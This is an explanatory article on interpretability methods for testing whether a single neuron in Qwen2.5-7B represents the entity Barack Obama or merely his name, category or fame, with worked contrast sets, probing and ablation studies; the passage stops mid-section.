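# Testing Whether a Neuron That Tracks a Named Entity Holds Information the Model Uses

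## What it means for a neuron to represent an entity

Large language models can answer many questions about people, places and organisations from training alone. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the inside of these models, have found single neurons that respond whenever a text mentions one particular person or place. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) describe many such neurons, which they call entity cells, in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. For their main example, they searched all the neurons in Qwen2.5-7B, an openly downloadable model from Alibaba, and found that neuron 10941 in layer 2 responds most strongly and steadily to Barack Obama. Reversing that neuron's contribution removed most of the model's recall about Obama and almost none of its recall about Donald Trump.

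A neuron represents an entity only if its activity carries information about the entity itself (the person, place, organisation or work, as distinct from any word for it) and later computation in the model depends on that information. A neuron could respond to every mention of Barack Obama without meeting both conditions. It might be responding to the word "Obama", to American presidents, or to anybody famous. Or it might track the man perfectly without later computation using that information.

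### How a model gets from a name to an answer

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Qwen2.5-7B's list has 152,064 entries, according to *Reviser* (2026). Rare names take several tokens. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva et al., 2023) gives the example of Pietro Mennea, whose name is split into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea".

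The model turns each token into a vector, a list of 3,584 numbers in Qwen2.5-7B, and passes these vectors through 28 layers. Each layer adds something to the vector at each token position, so the vector works as a running total. Researchers call it the residual stream. With $\ell$ for the number of the layer:

$$x^{\ell} = x^{\ell-1} + \text{attention}^{\ell} + \text{MLP}^{\ell}$$

The attention part carries information from earlier token positions to later ones. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) part works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each possible next token.

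Number 10941 is one of the neurons that make up an MLP layer. Each neuron has an input vector $k$, which acts as a detector: the layer compares it with the residual stream, and the comparison yields a single number, the activation $a$. Each neuron also has an output vector $v$, which the layer adds to the residual stream in proportion to the activation. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write the layer as a sum (a constant term left out):

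$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$$

Here $f$ is a simple function that turns negative values into zero in the model they studied. Neuron $i$ contributes only $a_i v_i$.

Qwen2.5 uses a slightly more elaborate type of neuron called SwiGLU (*Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, 2024). *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes this neuron as having two input vectors, $g$ and $u$, and an activation equal to the product $\text{Swish}(x \cdot g)\,(x \cdot u)$. Swish is a smooth function that stays near zero for strongly negative inputs and near the input itself for strongly positive ones. The activation can therefore be positive or negative. The output side works as before.

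The neuron's output vector is the same in every text, and only the number multiplying it changes. The neuron therefore adds a multiple of the same vector at the position of Obama's name whether a question concerns his wife or his birthplace. It is one of 18,944 neurons in its layer and about 530,000 in Qwen2.5-7B. It is in layer 2, which is the third layer because numbering starts at zero, so very little computation happens between the raw tokens and this neuron.

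Geva and colleagues (2023) traced what happens afterwards in GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older models with 1.5 and 6 billion parameters, as they complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" (the answer is Apple). In the early layers, MLP neurons add attributes of the subject to the vector at the last token of its name. Attention only runs backwards, so this token is the first position with access to the whole name. Attention then carries the relation, here ownership, to the end of the sentence. In the upper layers, attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) extract the matching attribute from the enriched name vector and move it to the final position. Geva and colleagues found this kind of extraction in about 70% of predictions.

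As part of their evidence, they stopped the final position from attending to the name in the middle and upper layers, and the probability of the correct answer fell by up to 60%. They also converted the name vector into vocabulary tokens and counted how many of the top 50, excluding common words, occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose to nearly half. It was 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J for the average of the name's raw token vectors, so the layers in between must have added most of the attributes.

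Newer work supports the order of these steps but complicates the account of which components perform them. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) reports, across four model architectures, that the relation begins to control the final position in the middle layers and the entity only in late ones. But *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) finds that Qwen-based models depend more on attention than on MLP layers for factual recall, whereas early MLP layers play the key role in GPT-style models. The running example is a Qwen model, so the GPT-2 account may not fully apply. The position does carry over, since neuron 10941 is in an early layer and Yona and colleagues measure it at the last token of the name. A neuron there is equally well placed to help identify who the text is about or to register that a certain word has just appeared.

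### Five readings of a selective neuron

The weakest interpretation is that the neuron detects a string. It responds to "Obama", or to "Barack" followed by "Obama", and its output vector only marks that this word has occurred. This is a serious possibility because the neuron is in an early layer. In their 2020 paper, Geva and colleagues took ten neurons from each layer of a 16-layer model and had graduate students look for patterns in the 25 text fragments that activated each neuron most. In layers 1 to 9 the patterns were mostly shallow, and often the fragments shared only their last word; one first-layer neuron responded to text ending in "substitutes". The upper layers had more neurons that responded to topics and meanings. That model was small by present standards, and a neuron in a larger one may be able to do more after two layers of processing. Still, Yona and colleagues' table of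 neurons lists the same neuron for the city of Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, as we would expect if it detected a name.

The neuron might instead track a category, such as American presidents, or familiarity, meaning that the name occurred often in training. Such a neuron would respond to Obama under any name, but also to many other people. An experimenter who compared Obama only with obscure or very different names might not notice this.

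A third possibility is that the neuron encodes the entity's identity but the model doesn't use that information. The neuron's activation goes up for Obama, however the text refers to him, and for no one else, but no later layer depends on the vector the neuron adds. The experiments on decodable information below give reasons to doubt that training removes such neurons, even though they seem wasteful.

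Yona and colleagues favour a stronger view, that their entity cells are access points. On this account, later layers read the neuron, and its signal determines which entity the text is about, but the facts about that entity are stored elsewhere, much as a library shelf mark leads to a book but contains none of its text.

The strongest reading is storage, meaning that the neuron's own weights hold facts about the entity. Its output vector would encode Hawaii and Michelle, and adding it to the residual stream would supply those facts directly.

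Four kinds of test can help decide between the readings. The first changes the name while keeping the entity, or the entity while keeping the name. Ablation removes the neuron's contribution, for instance by setting its activation to zero. Injection sets the activation to the value it takes when Obama is mentioned, but in a text that does not mention him. A weight edit permanently changes the neuron's output vector to try to change one fact. The table shows what each reading predicts in its pure form.

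| Reading | Changed name | Ablation | Injection | Weight edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the string | Inactive for descriptions and unrelated aliases; active for others with the same name | Recall drops for everything that goes by the name | Correct answers, as if the name stood in the text | Answers shift for everything that goes by the name |
| Tracks a category or fame | Active under any name, and for other members of the class | Recall drops across the class | Answers typical of the class, not specific to the entity | Answers shift across the class |
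| Carries identity, unread | Active under any name, for this entity only | No change | No change | No change |
| Access point | Active under any name, for this entity only | Recall drops for all facts about the entity and holds for others | Correct answers to many kinds of question | The entity's facts shift together |
| Stores facts | Active under any name, for this entity only | The facts held there disappear | The facts held there appear | One fact can change while the rest stay |

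Real neurons may be mixed cases. One neuron might respond to several strings that all name Obama and also, weakly, to other politicians. A detector for a dozen of Obama's names differs from a detector for Obama, but the difference only shows when the text refers to him in some other way, such as "the man who beat John McCain in 2008".

The first and fourth rows of the table are easy to confuse. A neuron might respond only to the string "Barack Obama", and later layers might use its output as one cue to what the text is about. Ablating the neuron makes the answer to a question about Obama's wife worse, because the question reaches those layers as though part of his name were missing. A question about Trump doesn't contain the string, so it is unaffected, and the effect looks specific to Obama. Replacing Obama's name with a placeholder letter and injecting the neuron's usual value gives the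 later layers the cue they would have received from the name, which restores the right answer. A detector of the name alone can therefore pass both tests, because the name is the model's only way to tell whom the question is about.

Trump is the wrong control for testing whether a neuron represents Barack Obama or only detects his name. If the neuron might detect just the string "Obama", better controls are Michelle Obama and the Japanese city of Obama, since removing a name detector should damage recall about them too. If it might detect his full name, a better test is to refer to him by a description that doesn't include the name. An injection can also succeed merely because a name makes certain words more likely to follow, as "Obama" does with "Michelle", whether or not the model has looked up whom he married. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that their scores, which depend mostly on the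 first token of the answer, can reflect this kind of lexical priming.

### Decodable information and used information

A neuron might track an entity even if nothing later in the model uses it, because information can be decodable without being used. Researchers drew this distinction for whole vectors before anyone applied it to entity neurons. Information is decodable if an observer can recover it from the model's activations, usually by training a small separate classifier called a probe. Information is used if later computation depends on it, so that removing or changing it changes what the model does. Checking whether neuron 10941 exceeds some threshold is a probe for Obama that uses one number, so even if the neuron is highly selective, the test shows only that the information is decodable.

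Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a model can carry information it has no use for. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which every main verb was in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from the networks' sentence vectors with 78% to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and did about as well on networks trained on an equal amount of ordinary data.

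Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been pretrained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started the networks from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell to between 60% and 63%. A language model's activations could likewise carry the name in a text simply because the name was in the input.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed decodable information from BERT, an early language model that predicts words from the context on both sides. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, deleted the directions in BERT's vectors that the probe relied on, and repeated this until no new probe could do better than guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words. A probe could identify where phrases begin with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing,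 but deleting that information barely changed BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Deleting the part of speech (noun, verb and so on) lowered it from 94.1% to 61.9%. Deleting the same number of random directions lowered it only to just under 90%, so general damage to the vectors does not explain most of the loss.

Over six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between a probe's accuracy and how much deleting the property reduced BERT's accuracy. Six is a small number for a correlation, but the phrase boundaries alone show that a probe can detect a property accurately even when deleting it has little effect. However, when they hid the word that BERT had to predict, deleting the two kinds of phrase boundary lowered its accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, so "unused" only means unused at a given layer for a given task.

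Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, show the same gap. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), small models process nested brackets, and a probe can recover how deep the nesting is, how far apart brackets lie in the tree that the nesting forms, and which bracket is currently open. Only the last of these has a causal role. Larger models sometimes fail to use the correct answer even when a probe can recover it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in one setting, a probe on the final layer recovered the right answer on 73.9% of the trials where the model gave a wrong one.

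A model can also use information that a probe reads poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects and found that swapping the contents of some positions in the middle layers changed the count, although a probe could read little about the count there. Examining the probe more closely doesn't settle what the model uses either; that requires intervening on the model and seeing what changes. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a probe for truthfulness into its component features and found that the features most closely aligned with the probe need not be the ones that drive the model's behaviour.

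### Causal relevance and causal role

A successful intervention may not show what operation a component performs. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates two steps. The first goes from represented information to used information, which is the distinction above. The second goes from causal relevance to causal role. A component is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour. Its causal role is the operation it performs, and removing components with different roles can produce the same effect.

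One of their examples comes from birdsong. Briefly silencing a certain region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts singing at once, but after permanent damage to the region the bird recovers its song. The sudden silencing evidently upsets other circuits downstream, so the immediate loss of song does not show that the region itself performs the missing function. In language models, later components can partly compensate when an experimenter ablates an attention head, by an amount that varies between inputs. A large effect from an ablation may therefore reflect disruption elsewhere, and no effect may mean that other components compensated. This makes the "no change" entries in the table weaker evidence than they appear to be that a neuron is unread.

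The drop in recall shows that the Obama neuron is causally relevant, at least under the intervention that Yona and colleagues used. It doesn't show whether the neuron is a name detector, an access point or a store of facts, since all three would be causally relevant. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the supposed operation before intervening and using it to predict what should change, where in the model, and what should stay the same.

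### Grandmother cells and concept cells

The name "entity cell" alludes to an old argument in neuroscience about whether one neuron can stand for one person or thing. Around 1969, Jerry Lettvin told his students at MIT a made-up story about a neurosurgeon who cures a patient's obsession with his mother by removing every brain cell that responds to her, then moves on to grandmother cells. "Grandmother cell" stuck as a name for the idea, mostly among people who thought it absurd. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had already seriously proposed something similar, which he called gnostic neurons.

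The idea of a grandmother cell became harder to dismiss in 2005, when Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues published recordings from epilepsy patients who had electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. Some neurons responded to very different pictures of one celebrity, and some also responded to the celebrity's name. *An extension of the localist representation theory*, which argues for grandmother cells, cites a neuron that responded to three pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name. The same neuron also responded, less strongly, to Whoopi Goldberg. The review *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the best-known of these cells, the Jennifer Aniston neuron, did not respond when Aniston stood next to Brad Pitt but did respond to her co-star Lisa Kudrow.

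In 2008, Quian Quiroga and colleagues denied that they had found grandmother cells. They reasoned that if a single neuron stood for each person, they would have almost no chance of recording from it while showing that person, because electrodes pick up a tiny sample of the region's neurons and a patient sees a limited set of pictures. Since experimenters do find neurons that respond to a particular person, many neurons must respond to each person, and each neuron probably responds to other things that the experimenters never showed. They called the code sparse, meaning that only a small fraction of neurons respond to any one thing, and later work uses the term "concept cells".

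An experimenter can record every neuron in a language model, which removes half of this difficulty. The other half remains because nobody can try every input, so a neuron that responds to Obama and to no other name on a list may still respond to names that are not on it. Outside language, *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) examined a model that makes predictions from tables of medical data. It found no neuron above 0.73 on a selectivity scale where 1 means that a neuron is associated with a single concept.

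Research on human neurons now distinguishes more strictly between responding to a picture and responding to the person in it. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports 314 neurons that responded to exactly one of the pictures shown. Of these, 86 also responded to the written name of what was in the picture, and the paper calls only those 86 "concept cells". The other 228 were just as selective among pictures, but they may have been responding to the image rather than to the person or thing in it.

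## Finding a candidate neuron and checking that the choice is stable

Before running a causal test of whether a neuron in Qwen2.5-7B represents Barack Obama, an experimenter has to pick one of the model's 530,432 MLP neurons. The usual searches rank neurons by how steadily they respond to the entity, how much they contribute to a correct answer, or how well they predict that a text mentions the entity. Each ranking has a top neuron whether or not any neuron represents Obama, so the experimenter also has to check that a slightly different search picks the same neuron.

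### Stability across prompts

Yona and colleagues searched for neurons that track each of 200 popular entities from PopQA, a set of questions based on the Wikidata database. For each entity they used prompts such as "The origin of Barack Obama" and "The role of Barack Obama", which keep the entity fixed while the attribute changes. They recorded the activation of every MLP neuron at the last token of the name.

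Raw activations are hard to compare because some neurons are highly active on almost any text. Yona and colleagues therefore measured each neuron on 399 generic prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in", and calculated its mean activation $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ at the final token. They used these to convert each activation $a$ on an entity prompt into a standardised reading:

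$$z = \frac{a - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}, \qquad \epsilon = 10^{-6}$$

A reading of 20 means that the neuron is 20 standard deviations above its average on the generic prompts. The stability score combines the readings from all the prompts about one entity:

$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z + \epsilon}$$

The neuron with the highest $S$ becomes the candidate. Because the formula squares the mean, a neuron whose activation drops far below its usual level can also have the highest $S$.

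The score does not compare the entity with other entities. The generic prompts only show how the neuron behaves at the end of an ordinary sentence fragment, so a neuron that responded to every name could score highly for all 200 entities. The 200 entities have almost as many different top neurons, so such neurons rarely rank first in practice. Besides the Madrid neuron, exceptions include the neuron shared by Troy and Helen of Troy and the one shared by Japan and the Empire of Japan. The names in each pair end in the same word, and Yona and colleagues took their readings at that word.

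The ranking depends heavily on the number of prompts. With only two, the standard deviation is half the difference between the readings. If a neuron gives readings of 20.5 and 19.5, its mean is 20 and its standard deviation is 0.5, so $S = 400/0.5 = 800$. If a much weaker neuron gives 3.005 and 2.995, its mean is 3 and its standard deviation is 0.005, so $S = 9/0.005 = 1{,}800$. The weaker neuron ranks higher only because its two readings happen to be close together.

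Such luck is common among half a million neurons. Suppose that 5,000 of them, fewer than 1%, average 3 on an entity's prompts, and that the difference between each neuron's two readings follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About 90 of them would score above 800 by chance. Yona and colleagues also ran the models in half precision, which rounds activations to a few significant digits, so two readings can be exactly equal. The denominator is then $\epsilon$, and a neuron averaging 3 scores nine million.

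A larger $\epsilon$ would mostly fix this. With $\epsilon = 1$, the strong neuron in the example scores 267 and the weak one scores 9. More prompts would also help, because a neuron is very unlikely to give nearly identical readings on 100 prompts by chance.

It is unclear how much this problem affects the published neurons. Yona and colleagues list 100 attributes as the full set used in their runs, some of them odd for a person, such as "market share". But they also say they used $K=2$ prompts per entity for localisation, and they warn that this can make the results for individual entities unstable. They don't explain how the two numbers fit together. A neuron chosen by chance would probably fail the ablation test that 131 of the 200 candidates passed, so the doubt is greatest for the other 69.

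For 99% of the entities, the top neuron is in layers 0 to 5, which contain 21% of the model's neurons. The two exceptions are "Power" (layer 22) and "Saw" (layer 27), both titles that are also ordinary words. Yona and colleagues point out that their search covers all 28 layers, so it doesn't force the top neurons to be in early layers.

The score may still contribute to the pattern. In the early layers, the vector at the last token of a name depends mostly on the name, which is the same in every prompt. By the later layers, attention has had more chances to mix in information from words like "origin" or "role", which makes the readings vary and lowers $S$. The top neuron for a common noun like "gravel" might be in an early layer for the same reason, and searching for it would be an easy control. This can't be the full explanation, because the same search gave an early profile in Qwen3-8B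 but broader and generally deeper ones in OLMo, Llama, Mistral and OpenLLaMA models.

### Contribution to a correct answer

A neuron can respond steadily to a name without affecting any answer. Gradient attribution selects neurons by their effect on a particular answer. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, applied it to a version of BERT with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons. They gave the model a fact with a blank in it, such as "The capital of Ireland is __", and scored each neuron by its contribution to the probability of "Dublin".

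Let $\bar{w}$ be the neuron's normal activation on the prompt $x$, and let $P_x(w)$ be the probability of the correct answer when the experimenter sets that activation to $w$. The attribution is

$$\text{Attr}(w) = \bar{w}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P_x(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

In this method, called integrated gradients, the experimenter raises the activation from zero to its normal value, measures how fast the probability is changing at each point, and adds up the changes. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 steps. *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that averaging along the path deals with saturation, which can make a single gradient misleading. A neuron that matters a lot may already have raised the probability so far that a small further change makes no difference.

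If only one neuron varies, as in the formula, the integral equals $P_x(\bar{w}) - P_x(0)$, the drop in the answer's probability from setting the neuron to zero. The method therefore selects neurons for their causal influence on one answer, which the stability score does not measure.

Dai and colleagues then looked for neurons that recurred across different wordings of the same fact. For each prompt they kept the neurons whose attribution was above 0.2 times the highest, then retained those shared by a large enough proportion of the prompts. They started this proportion at 70% and adjusted it until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five. Because of this adjustment, the resulting average of 4.13 is not an estimate of how many neurons a fact needs.

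The overlap between facts is more informative. Facts about different relations shared only 0.09 neurons on average. When Dai and colleagues ranked neurons by raw activation instead, these facts shared 1.92 of about four neurons, so a search based on activation needs something like Yona and colleagues' standardisation.

Dai and colleagues found most of their neurons in BERT's top layers, which doesn't conflict with the entity cells found in early layers because the two searches looked at different tokens. Dai and colleagues examined neurons at the blank, where the model predicts the answer, whereas Yona and colleagues examined neurons at the name. Dai and colleagues also kept the fact fixed and varied its wording, while Yona and colleagues kept the entity fixed and varied the attribute. To find an entity neuron by attribution, an experimenter could ask about Obama's wife, birthplace and party,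 calculate attributions at the last token of his name, and keep the neurons that recur across all the questions.

Researchers still use integrated gradients widely. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) applied the method to Mistral and LLaMA models and located knowledge neurons in the middle and final layers. The study assumes that the same neurons express a fact in every context. *Truth Neurons* (2025) uses the method to look for neurons connected with truthfulness, and *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) uses an adapted version as its baseline for locating knowledge. But *Beyond Neural Incompatibility* (2025) cites evidence that different sets of neurons can encode the same fact, so a neuron with high attribution may not be the only one that encodes it.

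*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) raises a more basic doubt about whether the top neurons hold particular facts. Balogh applied the method of Dai and colleagues to the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, using 20 factual prompts. Eight neurons each appeared among the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, although neurons for specific facts should differ between "Paris" and "Jupiter". Setting each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points on average.

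Attribution measures what an answer loses when a single neuron goes to zero. Neurons can interact when an experimenter removes 20 together, so the increase does not contradict the attribution scores. Balogh interprets this as evidence that these neurons adjust predictions in general, and that integrated gradients does not distinguish influencing an answer from storing it. His evidence comes from one layer of a small model, and he leaves open whether the criticism applies to BERT. His result is still a good reason to run an attribution search on unrelated entities and discard any neuron that keeps coming up.

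### Predicting the entity from a few neurons

In sparse probing, the experimenter trains a classifier that can use only a small number of neurons, $k$, and checks which ones it uses. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) developed the approach on seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and tested more than 100 features, including programming languages, parts of speech and people's occupations.

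To find a candidate neuron for Obama, the experimenter collects texts that mention him and texts that don't, and records the activations in one layer. They then select the $k$ neurons that best separate the two groups. A simple method is to rank neurons by the difference between their average activations in each group. Gurnee and colleagues also trained a series of probes, each time keeping only the neurons with the largest weights, and for small $k$ they used an algorithm that can find a provably optimal set among the neurons left after an initial filter. The experimenter then trains a final probe on the selected neurons and tests it on new texts. With $k=1$, the probe is one neuron and a threshold.

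Gurnee and colleagues measure a probe's success by precision, the share of its detections that are correct, and recall, the share of real cases it detects. Together, these help show what a neuron responds to. A neuron that is active for every American president would have high recall for Obama but low precision, while one that is active for "Barack Obama" but not for "Obama" alone would have high precision but low recall.

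These numbers depend on which texts without Obama are used for comparison. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of searching for a neuron that detects politicians. If the comparison texts contain only random words, a neuron for people in general will do almost as well. With a probe, the experimenter at least has to choose a comparison, whereas the stability score's only comparison is with the generic prompts.

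Gurnee and colleagues' results also give a reason to be cautious about early layers. Many early neurons in Pythia respond to large numbers of unrelated word sequences, and the models represent a compound such as "social security" by a combination of several such neurons. From the weights, they infer that the first quarter of the MLP layers uses far more superposition than later layers, representing more features than there are neurons by overlapping patterns of activity. Almost all of Yona and colleagues' candidates are in the corresponding part of Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen may differ from Pythia, but an experimenter should check whether a probe with five neurons detects Obama much better than a probe with one. If it does, a set of neurons or a direction may be a better unit to test than the single candidate.

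### Prediction without a unique location

A probe can predict a feature accurately from one neuron even when many others would work just as well. Sparse probes often use an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. If two neurons always have the same activation, a weight of 1 on either one gives the same predictions and the same penalty as a weight of 0.5 on each, so an accident of the data or the fitting procedure determines which neurons the probe uses. An L2 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, is half as large for the even split, so it spreads the weight across both neurons.

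Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested for this problem when they re-examined a 2025 claim by Gao and colleagues that a very small set of neurons detects and influences hallucination (producing content that the facts or context don't support). They used Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google with 348,160 MLP neurons, and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of it. The models answered 2,000 questions from each of three collections: TriviaQA (general trivia), BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ-Open (questions people asked on the web).

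Each model answered every question ten times. Cavus and colleagues kept only the questions where all ten answers were right or all ten were wrong, then trained an L1 probe on the neurons' contributions to tell the two groups apart. The probes for Gemma selected between four and ten neurons. On BioASQ, the probe ranked a random wrong case above a random right one 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On NQ-Open, it did so only 63% of the time.

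They then ran five diagnostics on the selected neurons. The table gives their results and a version of each check for an entity neuron. Overlap in the second and fifth rows is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that the warning levels are rules of thumb.

| Diagnostic | Warning sign | Hallucination neurons | Entity neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
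| Correlation with unselected neurons | More than about 30% have a correlation above 0.7 | 19 of 22 do | Correlate the candidate with all other neurons over mentions of many entities |
| Repeated selection on resampled data | Average overlap below 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.69 | Repeat the search with different prompts and count how often the same neuron comes top |
| Agreement between sparse (L1) and dense (L2) rankings | Less than 50% of the selected neurons in common | 0% to 25% | Compare the top neurons by stability, attribution and sparse probing |
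| Intervention on control neurons | No larger effect than random neurons in the same layers | Small effects, discussed below | Also ablate the runner-up and equally active neurons in the same layer |
| Selection on other datasets and models | Average overlap near zero | 0 to 0.29 between datasets; none common to all three | Repeat the search on natural sentences and in related models |

The intervention gave only weak evidence for the selected neurons. Setting them to zero lowered Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%. Setting random neurons from the same layers to zero lowered it to 48.2%, so the selection accounted for only one percentage point of the drop. In MedGemma on BioASQ, zeroing the selected neurons lowered accuracy from 48.6% to 47.7%, while zeroing random neurons raised it to 50.4%, a change twice as large.

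Cavus and colleagues say both effects are statistically significant and exceed the random baseline. But their significance test compares the suppressed model with the normal one, not with the random control. They also did not check whether the suppression damaged the model's other abilities.

Cavus and colleagues' probes worked across datasets even when the selected neurons did not overlap. The NQ-Open probe scored 0.809 on BioASQ, where guessing would score 0.5, although it shared no neurons with the BioASQ probe. The information about hallucination must therefore be available from more than one small set of neurons. A few neurons did recur. For example, neuron 4146 in layer 16 was selected for both TriviaQA and BioASQ in Gemma, and again for BioASQ in MedGemma. Cavus and colleagues suggest testing this neuron further, but they do not claim that it is the only location.

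The same could be true of the Obama neuron. Yona and colleagues' search uses no L1 penalty, but it also returns one neuron, though many may respond to the same name. The simplest check would be to publish the second-highest score alongside the highest. If neuron 10941 scores ten times as high as any other, the choice is probably stable. If twenty neurons score within a few percent of it, any of them could have been "the Obama neuron", and the experimenter should test them all.

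Resampling the prompts is especially important if the search used only two prompts. An experimenter could draw fifty pairs from the 100 templates, repeat the search for each pair, and report how often each neuron ranks first. The templates always place the name at the end, after "of", so the experimenter should also repeat the search on ordinary sentences with the name in other positions.

### The same neurons after instruction tuning

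Yona and colleagues repeated their search in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version of the base model trained further to follow instructions. The top neuron was the same for 190 of the 200 entities, including Obama. For nine of the other ten, the new top neuron was in a different layer. In the instruction-tuned model, 123 candidates passed the ablation test, compared with 131 in the base model.

This is some evidence against lucky matches. A neuron that came top because its readings differed by a hundredth would probably lose its place if training shifted them slightly. But if the tuning hardly changed the early layers, a lucky choice would keep its place too, particularly if the prompts were the same.

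The result also can't show that the neurons represent entities, since a neuron that only detects the string "Obama" would be just as likely to survive tuning. It isn't an independent replication either, because the tuned model inherited its neurons from the base model. In Qwen3-8B, the top neuron for Obama is number 2883 in layer 0. The change of number is uninformative because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary in separately trained models. The relevant test is whether the new neuron behaves the same way, and Yona and colleagues report that its effect under injection was weak in the small subset they tested.

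## Separating the entity from its name, its category and its fame

Every prompt used to find neuron 10941 contained the words "Barack Obama", so the search could not show whether the neuron responds to the man, his name, his office or his fame. Before intervening on the neuron, an experimenter can distinguish these possibilities by recording its activation on a contrast set, which consists of texts in which the entity, name, category and fame vary independently.

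### A contrast set for Georgia

The name "Georgia", for example, can refer to the country or the US state. Yona and colleagues list neuron 12233 in layer 1 as the top neuron for that name. They categorize Georgia as a location without specifying which one, and a prompt such as "The origin of Georgia" fits both.

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a neuron tracks the country. The table shows a small contrast set, with invented readings for five hypothetical neurons at the last word of each text. The readings are in standard deviations above each neuron's usual level, as in the stability search.

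| Text | What it tests | Detects the word "Georgia" | Detects countries | Detects famous things | Detects several names for Georgia | Tracks the country Georgia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tbilisi is the largest city in Georgia | Starting point | 20 | 19 | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| Atlanta is the largest city in Georgia | Same name, different entity | 20 | 2 | 15 | 19 | 1 |
| Tbilisi is the largest city in Sakartvelo | Same entity, different name | 0 | 16 | 9 | 17 | 18 |
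| Tbilisi is not far from Armenia | Same category, different entity | 0 | 19 | 14 | 1 | 1 |
| Steven Spielberg directed Jurassic Park | Similar fame, different category | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| She moved to the country where Stalin was born | Description without the name | 0 | 12 | 10 | 1 | 15 |

The sentences about Tbilisi and Atlanta are the most useful pair, because both end in "Georgia" and differ only in which Georgia they are about. A neuron that tracks the country should be active for the Tbilisi sentence and almost inactive for the Atlanta one. "Sakartvelo", the country's name in its own language, tests whether the neuron still responds when the name changes but the country stays the same. The sentence about Armenia keeps the word "Tbilisi", so it shows whether the neuron responds to that word or to anything about the Caucasus.

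An experimenter who tested only aliases would mistake the neuron that detects several names for one that tracks the country, because it responds to both "Georgia" and "Sakartvelo" and ignores Armenia. Only the sentence about Atlanta and the description show that it detects the names themselves, since it responds to "Georgia" when the word means the US state and doesn't respond when the country is described without being named.

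A neuron could distinguish the two Georgias and still fail to respond to the description. That failure would be harder to interpret in layer 1 or 2, because the model has done very little computation by then to work out where Stalin was born. The neuron might help the model retrieve facts about the country when a text names it, while the model retrieves the same facts from descriptions by another route. The experimenter should then claim only that the neuron represents the entity when it is named.

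The clue to which Georgia is meant has to come before the name, because the model can attend only to earlier text. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, avoid this restriction by giving the model each sentence twice and recording activations at the second occurrence of the name, when the model has already processed the whole sentence. A description of Georgia that mentions Stalin also needs a control in which "Lenin" replaces "Stalin". The description then fits Russia, so a neuron for Georgia should become inactive.

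The experimenter should check that the model can interpret each alias, for instance by asking for the capital of Sakartvelo. If the model can't answer, we would expect the neuron to be inactive whatever its function. One sentence per row is too few, but with twenty the experimenter can see whether the readings for the two Georgias overlap.

Translation is another way to separate an entity from its name. English uses "Georgia" for both the country and the US state, but Russian uses Грузия for the country and Джорджия for the state. A neuron that tracks the country should respond to Грузия and not to Джорджия, even though Джорджия sounds much more like "Georgia".

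### Aliases, acronyms and other scripts

Yona and colleagues ran the test that keeps the entity and changes its name. They put a different name for the entity into the same prompt templates, searched all the neurons again, and checked whether the same neuron ranked first.

The search returned neuron 10941 for most of the spelling and phrasing variants of "Barack Obama". This is limited evidence that the neuron tracks the person rather than his name. A misspelling like "Barak Obama" leaves the surname intact, and the search uses activations at the end of the surname, so a neuron that detects only "Obama" would give the same result.

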